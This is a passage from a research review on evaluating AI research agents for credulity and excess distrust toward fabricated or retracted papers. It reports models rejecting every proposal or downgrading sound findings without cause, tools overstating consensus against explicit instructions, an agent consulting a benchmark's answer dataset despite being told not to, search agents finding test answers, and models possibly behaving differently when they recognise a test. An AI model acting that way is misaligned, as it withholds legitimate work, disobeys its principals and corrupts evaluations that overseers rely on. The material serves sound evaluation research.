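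A model can also learn to recognize the consequences of a retraction. Databases often add "RETRACTED" to a title, and the offline models that Thelwall tested seemed to rely on little else. Citation counts can reveal a retraction too, because scientists may cite a paper less after a journal withdraws it.

### Matched controls, date splits and planted errors

Fletcher and Stevenson (2025), in *Predicting retracted research*, tried to prevent these shortcuts by matching each retracted article with an unretracted one from the same journal and year, and by excluding articles that contained words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn". That left 9,028 articles, half of them retracted. The best of 14 trained models, a small Llama, was right 68% of the time. A flag from it has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, so it would raise an article's chance of being retracted from 3% to about 6%.

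Other models were either too suspicious or too trusting. After the same fine-tuning, an instruction-tuned Llama identified 95% of the retracted papers but classified only 12% of the others as not retracted. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified every paper as not retracted.

Matching papers on publication year did not stop the simpler models from using it as a shortcut, since removing that feature hurt them more than removing any other. The researchers think the models had learned how retractions rose over the period. They also balanced the two groups after matching, which may have broken up some pairs. Developers should keep the two papers of each pair together when dividing data for training and testing, as Markowitz did.

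Matching also mislabels some papers, because some of the controls will be undetected fabrications from the same journals. Training would penalize the detector each time it correctly flagged one, so it would learn to pass the kinds of fabrications that editors had missed. Checking the controls by hand would help, but it is slow. Choosing them from elite journals, as Scancar and colleagues partly did, gives cleaner labels but lets the detector use prestige as a shortcut again.

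A developer can also split the data by date, training on older papers and testing on newer ones. This shows whether the model has learned signs of fabrication that still appear in newer papers, or only the habits of a few paper mills that have since closed. However, the newest papers have the least reliable labels, because journals haven't had time to retract the bad ones. Waiting a few years solves that problem, but then the test won't include fabrications made with the latest language models.

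Planted errors avoid most of this, since the developer knows which copy contains the error. The unaltered copy may have mistakes of its own, but both copies share them. The model could still learn to spot the editing instead of the error. If GPT-5 wrote every altered passage, for example, the model could learn to recognize GPT-5's style. Having GPT-5 also reword the corresponding passage in the sound copy, without changing its meaning, should hide the difference. To check for this problem, a developer could train on errors written by GPT-5 and test on errors written by Gemini.

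Training on planted errors can't prepare a model to detect competent fabrication, which may leave no trace in the text. To teach a model to check a paper against its registry entry, as Aust and Weisshäupl checked the Frass trial, a developer would need pairs of examples with the same paper but different registry entries.

### Training, tools and separate checkers

Ordinary software can look up retractions and check simple arithmetic, so developers don't need to train agents to do those things. Training is more useful for teaching agents to decide when to run such checks, judge whether a method could have produced the result, and give a paper less weight after it fails a check. Models in the chat experiment often did badly at the last of these, endorsing an analyst whose statistics they had just questioned.

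A separate checker can make the judgment instead of the model that writes the report. In *R2VC* (2026), one model scores a claim against evidence, and a second, very simple model turns that score into a calibrated probability. The system answers "uncertain" if either the score or the probability is too low. A developer can replace one part without retraining the others.

Damani and colleagues compared the two designs, though for answers and not for sources. A second model trained only to predict whether the first was right had a calibration gap of 0.07, compared with 0.03 for a single model trained both to answer and to predict whether it was right. On unfamiliar questions, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.21, respectively. The separate checker's confidence estimates were therefore only slightly less accurate, but using it meant running two large models.

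Chen and colleagues had one fine-tuned model argue that an article was sound, another argue that it should be retracted, and a third decide. F1 fell slightly, from 76.2 to 73.5, but the number of apparent bias cases dropped by 30%. Adding related articles from PubMed cut F1 to 49.9. Those articles were all unretracted, and perhaps the model took their similarity to the paper as support for it.

Search engines can also use reliability ratings to rank results. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance score by a rating for its type of source. In a collection of 120 health documents, this kept out more of the low-credibility material. But the method assumes that unreliable documents come from recognizable types of source, so its ratings don't distinguish a paper-mill article from a sound journal article.

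Training can also reduce a harmful bias without erasing useful preferences. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned models to be less influenced by repeated text, and the models kept at least 72.5% of their original preferences among sources.

The table below compares what researchers have tried with what an agent judging papers would need. The last column lists the gaps left by the studies described here.

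| Method | Tested so far | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ in validity | As test material, by Pradhan and Goley and in *FLAWS* | Training on them |
| Pairs that differ in the source's reputation | Small fact-checking models (Su and colleagues) and a retraction predictor (Chen and colleagues) | Research agents that run their own searches |
| Scoring-rule rewards | A model's confidence in its own answers (Damani and colleagues) | Confidence that a cited paper is sound |
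| Credibility labels | News and general questions with mostly accurate labels (Pan and colleagues) | Scientific papers whose labels may be wrong |
| Rewards for citations | Whether the source supports the statement (*DEEPRUBRIC*) | Whether the source deserves belief |
| Separate trained checker | Fact checking (*R2VC*) and retraction prediction | Checking every source in a long report |

The most promising untested combination would train the agent on whole research tasks. The developer would put either the sound or the flawed copy of a paper among the search results, leave the lookup tools on, and ask the agent how confident it is in each main finding. An agent that answered 50% for both copies would have a Brier penalty of 0.25 each time. If the finding was true in the sound copy and false in the flawed one, an agent that answered 90% for the first and 10% for the second would have a penalty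 of 0.01. The developer would therefore have to make the finding in the flawed copy false, as well as changing the evidence for it, because a badly run study can still reach a correct conclusion.

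## Testing agents for both credulity and excess distrust

After training an agent on pairs of sound and flawed papers, a developer needs to check whether it judges papers better or just doubts them more. A test that counts only misplaced trust can't distinguish the two.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a test that counts only false approvals can be. It reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, the machine-learning conference, and asked 12 models whether each proposal's experiments could properly test its hypothesis. Reviewers had rated 458 of the original papers low for soundness and 641 high. Given an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the low-rated proposals on average. When told to answer "low" unless a design was clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of them, but their approval rate for high-rated proposals also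 fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals, which would be a perfect result on a test that counted only false approvals.

Scores that combine the two errors can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to benefit from the strict prompt, because its macro F1, which gives equal weight to the two groups of proposals, rose from 60.2 to 69.1. It rejected 72.2% of the low-rated proposals, up from 28.2%, but also 33.6% of the high-rated ones, up from 2.8%. These rates imply that its d′ fell from about 1.3 to 1.0, meaning it became slightly worse at telling the groups apart. The combined score rose because the prompt shifted the model's threshold for rejecting proposals. Testers should therefore publish both error rates.

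### The retraction-aware score

*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for how well an AI scientist handles retracted papers:

R = 1 − (retracted citations used without warning ÷ claim-supporting citations)

If the report has no claim-supporting citations, the divisor is 1. Mentioning a retracted paper as history doesn't lower the score. Citations that support no claim don't count, so an agent can't improve its score by adding irrelevant references. If a report for the family asking about homeopathy had 40 claim-supporting citations, including the Frass trial cited without a warning, it would score 1 − 1/40, or 0.975.

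The score barely separates careful agents from careless ones on ordinary topics. Kargi Chauhan, who proposed it, points out that retractions are so rare that an agent citing broadly would often score about 0.998. At that rate, 96% of reports with 20 citations would contain no retracted paper and score 1, even if the agent never checked for retractions. Chauhan considers the score informative mainly on contested or fraud-prone topics, where retracted papers are concentrated. Even there, adding relevant citations reduces the penalty for a mistake. With 200 supporting citations instead of 40, the unflagged Frass trial would lower the score by only 0.005, although the family would read the same false claim.

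An agent can also get a perfect score by citing nothing, since 1 − 0/1 = 1, or by putting a warning on every source, because the formula doesn't penalize doubting sound papers.

The score also leaves out dubious papers that journals haven't retracted, which by the earlier estimates are about 96% of all dubious papers. Between 2020 and November 2025, an agent could have repeated the 435-day figure without losing a point. The score is still an easy way to test whether an agent looks up retractions, as long as testers also count its warnings on sound papers.

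### What current benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks for research agents reward coverage and accurate citation. DeepResearch Bench grades reports on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and assesses citations separately, according to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026). *DRBench Pro* (2026) measures how broadly and deeply a report covers a topic. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes ScholarQA-CS2, which averages four measures of whether answers are complete, relevant and properly cited.

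Coverage measures penalize excess distrust indirectly. For example, *DR3-Eval* (2026) calculates the share of required documents that a report cites, so an agent loses marks if it discards a sound one. But it loses the same marks if its search never found the document, and this measure doesn't penalize an agent for citing everything.

Perplexity's *DRACO* (2026) has 100 tasks drawn from users' requests, and a judge model checks each report against an average of 39 weighted criteria. Of the 3,934 criteria, 415 deduct points, and a report can lose 500 points for a dangerous medical recommendation. The published examples of faults include unsupported claims and irrelevant content but not needless doubt. The citation criteria reward citing primary sources, which include the Frass trial.

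Other benchmarks come closer to testing source reliability. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) includes tasks on conflicts between sources. *DREAM* (2026) sorts the measures in existing benchmarks into four groups. One group covers source quality, but part of it measures whether the citations support the claims. Among the tests with planted falsehoods, *DRNoise* penalizes blanket distrust, while the MisKnow test by Zhu and colleagues does not.

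A pilot benchmark, *CalBrief* (2026), penalizes needless doubt. Models rated how strongly a set of papers supported each of 96 takeaways. Human checkers had confirmed the correct rating as "moderate" for 61 and "weak" for 35. A method meant to calibrate these ratings rated only 2 of the 61 as moderate and downgraded the rest, 21 of them to "insufficient evidence". It often downgraded conclusions about benchmark results for lacking evidence from deployment, even when they made no claim about deployment. The correct rating was never "insufficient evidence", so the benchmark detects needless doubt better than credulity.

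### A literature review with 102 articles

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to real research. The researchers started from a published review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM each received all the articles and wrote a synthesis on ten themes.

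Four of the themes in the prompt reflected concerns from the published review, so the test cannot show whether the tools would have noticed those problems unprompted. Even with this help, all three overstated how much the literature agreed. One wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt prohibited describing anything as consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as did several of the articles. But the 1968 paper that defined the pattern describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. The synthesis had repeated an error in the literature, so checking its citations would not have revealed the mistake.

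The test also suggests that instructions penalizing only one kind of error may make syntheses less insightful. The prompt's rules about evidence all discouraged unsupported statements, and none rewarded a justified interpretation. Two experts found the syntheses largely accurate but not insightful, which the researchers partly blame on the prompt. That explanation remains a guess because each tool ran once on one topic and nobody tried a different prompt.

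### Four kinds of paper

A balanced test needs papers that vary in both plausibility and soundness. The table shows how three shortcuts would perform on each kind of paper.

| Kind of paper | Trust everything | Doubt everything | Go by plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible and sound | right | wrong | right |
| Plausible and fabricated | wrong | right | wrong |
| Implausible and sound | right | wrong | wrong |
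| Implausible and dubious | wrong | right | right |

If a test has equal numbers of plausible sound papers, implausible sound papers, plausible dubious papers and implausible dubious papers, an agent that trusts everything, distrusts everything or goes by plausibility alone will be right half the time. If testers used only plausible sound papers and implausible dubious ones, such as ordinary drug trials and homeopathy trials, an agent that went by plausibility would get everything right without checking anything. Testers therefore learn most about whether an agent examines the evidence from plausible fabrications and implausible sound papers.

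Sound papers with plausible claims are easy to find. Testers can choose ordinary papers whose results other groups have repeated, from the same journals and years as the dubious ones. They can use papers reporting evidence for homeopathy, telepathy or arsenic in bacterial DNA as the dubious papers with implausible claims.

For plausible fabrications, testers can use papers that journals later retracted for invented data, as they appeared before the retraction. These papers include only fabrications that were caught, so planted errors are a useful supplement. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples, such as adding "p = 0.08" to a claim of significance, or changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods".

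*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) uses subtler flaws, planted in experiment designs from prominent machine-learning papers. A model rewrote each design to add one flaw, such as tuning one method more than the method it is compared with, and the median edit changed only 2% of the text. Models then had to pick the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs of original and flawed versions, which excluded pairs that a panel of models solved easily. An agent can't do better by becoming more suspicious of both designs, because it has to choose one.

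The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, chose correctly in both presentation orders for 78% to 79% of the pairs of designs, while guessing would give 25%. Opus 4.6 did so for only 43%, though it was right about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately. Models often preferred a flawed design because it looked more specific, transparent or conventional. In one case, a model excused an information leak because the design disclosed it. Human checkers estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid, so some apparent errors may be faults in the test.

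Sound papers with implausible results are the hardest test cases to find. The discoveries of ulcer bacteria and prions are examples, but every current model's training data includes their later confirmation. Testers need surprising results that other groups confirmed after the model's training data ended, and there may be few of these. The agent also needs access to the confirming studies. If a claim starts with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being true, an agent should still doubt it after one good study, even if it later turns out to be true. A test that counted this doubt as a mistake would penalize good reasoning.

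### What to measure

Testers should report sensitivity and specificity for each kind of paper, because an agent that flags every surprising result can go unnoticed in pooled figures. They can also ask the agent for the probability that each main finding is true and calculate the Brier score of its answers.

Testers can also measure how much more weight an agent gives a valid version of a paper than an invalid one. The agent does the same task twice, once with each version among its sources, and testers compare how far each version moves the agent's conclusion. The Source Preference Index works when the conclusion is a numerical estimate. Testers should report the two weights as well as the gap between them, because the gap is zero whether an agent ignores both versions or believes them equally.

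Finally, testers can measure how many sound papers disappear from the final report:

loss = sound, relevant papers found but given no weight ÷ sound, relevant papers found

Reports also leave papers out for reasons other than distrust, such as length. Testers can run the same agent with and without its skeptical instructions and attribute only the difference to skepticism. An agent could also avoid losses by citing everything. Claude Code cited all 18 articles that discussed the Spanish plume in depth, but only by citing 79 of the 102 articles. Testers should therefore report the loss alongside the weight gap.

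### Two agents on the same test

Suppose a test has 100 papers of each kind. Agent D mostly judges claims by how plausible they sound, while Agent E checks the numbers and looks for replications.

| Papers flagged out of 100 | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible and sound | 5 | 10 |
| Plausible and fabricated | 15 | 55 |
| Implausible and sound | 80 | 25 |
| Implausible and dubious | 98 | 90 |

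If the test included only plausible sound papers and implausible dubious ones, agent D would score higher than agent E, classifying 96.5% of papers correctly against E's 90%. When the test also includes implausible sound papers and plausible dubious ones, D gets 57% right and E gets 77.5%.

| Measure over all 400 papers | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| Specificity | 57.5% | 82.5% |
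| d′ | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Brier score, if the agent says 90% for flagged papers and 10% for the rest | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Sound papers lost, if the agent leaves out everything it flags | 85 of 200 | 35 of 200 |

D's Brier score is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

Half of the papers in this test are dubious, far more than an agent would meet in practice. Suppose an ordinary search returns 950 plausible sound papers, 20 implausible sound ones, 24 plausible fabrications and 6 implausible dubious papers. D would flag about 9 of the 30 dubious papers and 64 sound ones, while E would flag about 19 dubious papers and 100 sound ones. Only 13% of D's flags and 16% of E's would be correct. E wrongly flags more papers than D in this search because it flags twice as many of the plausible sound papers, which make up most of the results. At these thresholds, E is the better choice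 only if missing a dubious paper is more than about four times as bad as falsely flagging a sound one.

A test meant to predict performance in ordinary use needs many more ordinary sound papers than papers of other kinds. If an agent wrongly flags 10 out of 100 sound papers, its true false-flag rate could be about 6% to 17%. Among 950 sound papers, that would be about 50 to 165 false flags.

### Leaks in the test

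An agent may recognize a retracted paper from its label without judging the content. The offline models that Thelwall tested missed most of the famous retractions. However, the comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and the models identified these in eight of nine attempts. Testers should use the title, PDF and database entry as they were before the retraction notice.

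Removing these labels doesn't remove what a model learned in training. To check for this, testers can turn off search, give the model each paper's title, ask whether the journal retracted it, and exclude the papers whose retraction the model remembers. They should not ask whether the paper is reliable, because a model can reasonably doubt an implausible title without remembering the paper. A model may also remember that a result was controversial without remembering the retraction, so papers retracted after its training data ended are safer to use. Testers have to find new ones for each new model.

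Agents that search can also find a benchmark's answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without, so these leaks could hardly have raised its score. Across the six benchmarks they studied, the researchers estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. On one of these benchmarks, another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, went from 19% to 79% accuracy in the turn after it found an answer.

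When a test uses a retracted paper, an article about the retraction effectively gives away the answer, but in real use an agent ought to find that article. Testers can run each task twice, once with the open web to measure whether the agent looks for warnings, and once with a fixed collection of pages from before the first public criticism to measure whether it can spot the problem itself. Telling an agent not to look at the answers isn't enough. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked NotebookLM to search for articles, its search used their benchmark's public dataset despite an instruction not to. Wang's team recommends isolated collections, complete search logs and restricted access to test questions.

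An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. A long run of fabricated papers would be an obvious clue, so testers can include only one dubious paper in each long task. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes that praising caution or confidence in a prompt can change how often a model hedges, and raises the question of whether this reflects a change in ability or only in threshold. It recommends keeping the tasks fixed and varying only the wording. Testers can present the same papers once as an exam and once as part of an ordinary research request, then compare d′ and c.

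### Who grades the answers

Developers often have a model grade reports because human grading is slow, but model graders miss many errors. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 models as judges. The researchers copied research agents' work and planted one failure in each copy, such as a claim that the evidence doesn't support. A judge scored the original and the copy separately and was right if the original got the higher score. The best judge for each type of failure was right 45.7% of the time on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on final reports. Ties counted as wrong, so these figures don't mean the judges did worse than guessing. Many probably didn't notice the difference.

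Judging one step or passage at a time helped, though the best accuracy was still only about 57%. Newer judges may do better, but a general quality grade is a poor way to learn how an agent treated one dubious paper. Narrow questions work better. For example, when the question was whether a report endorsed a particular false conclusion, the judge model that Zhu's team used nearly always agreed with human readers.

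Excess distrust is harder to grade than credulity because even a sound paper has real flaws. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, judges often disagreed about complaints against clean papers. Testers can avoid part of the problem by grading how the agent used a paper instead of whether it criticized the paper. Software can check the agent's stated probability, and a judge model can judge whether the agent's report relied on the finding.

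Human experts make mistakes too. The two who rated the Spanish plume syntheses gave identical scores only 24% of the time and ranked the three tools differently. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts more directly in *DeepFact*. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports on topics the specialists had published on, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists knew about these tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, but they got only 60.8% of the test claims right.

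Four in five of the hidden claims were false or unsupported, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 80%. The experts' 60.8% accuracy means they caught between about half and three-quarters of the planted errors, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many good claims they wrongly rejected.

The same experts did much better as auditors. In each of four rounds, an AI checker submitted evidence wherever it disagreed with the current answer key, and an expert decided whether to change the key. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. This method could make a large test practical, but the key may pick up errors that the AI checkers share, particularly if developers later use it to test similar models. Planted errors carry less of this risk, because the testers know which copy they altered.
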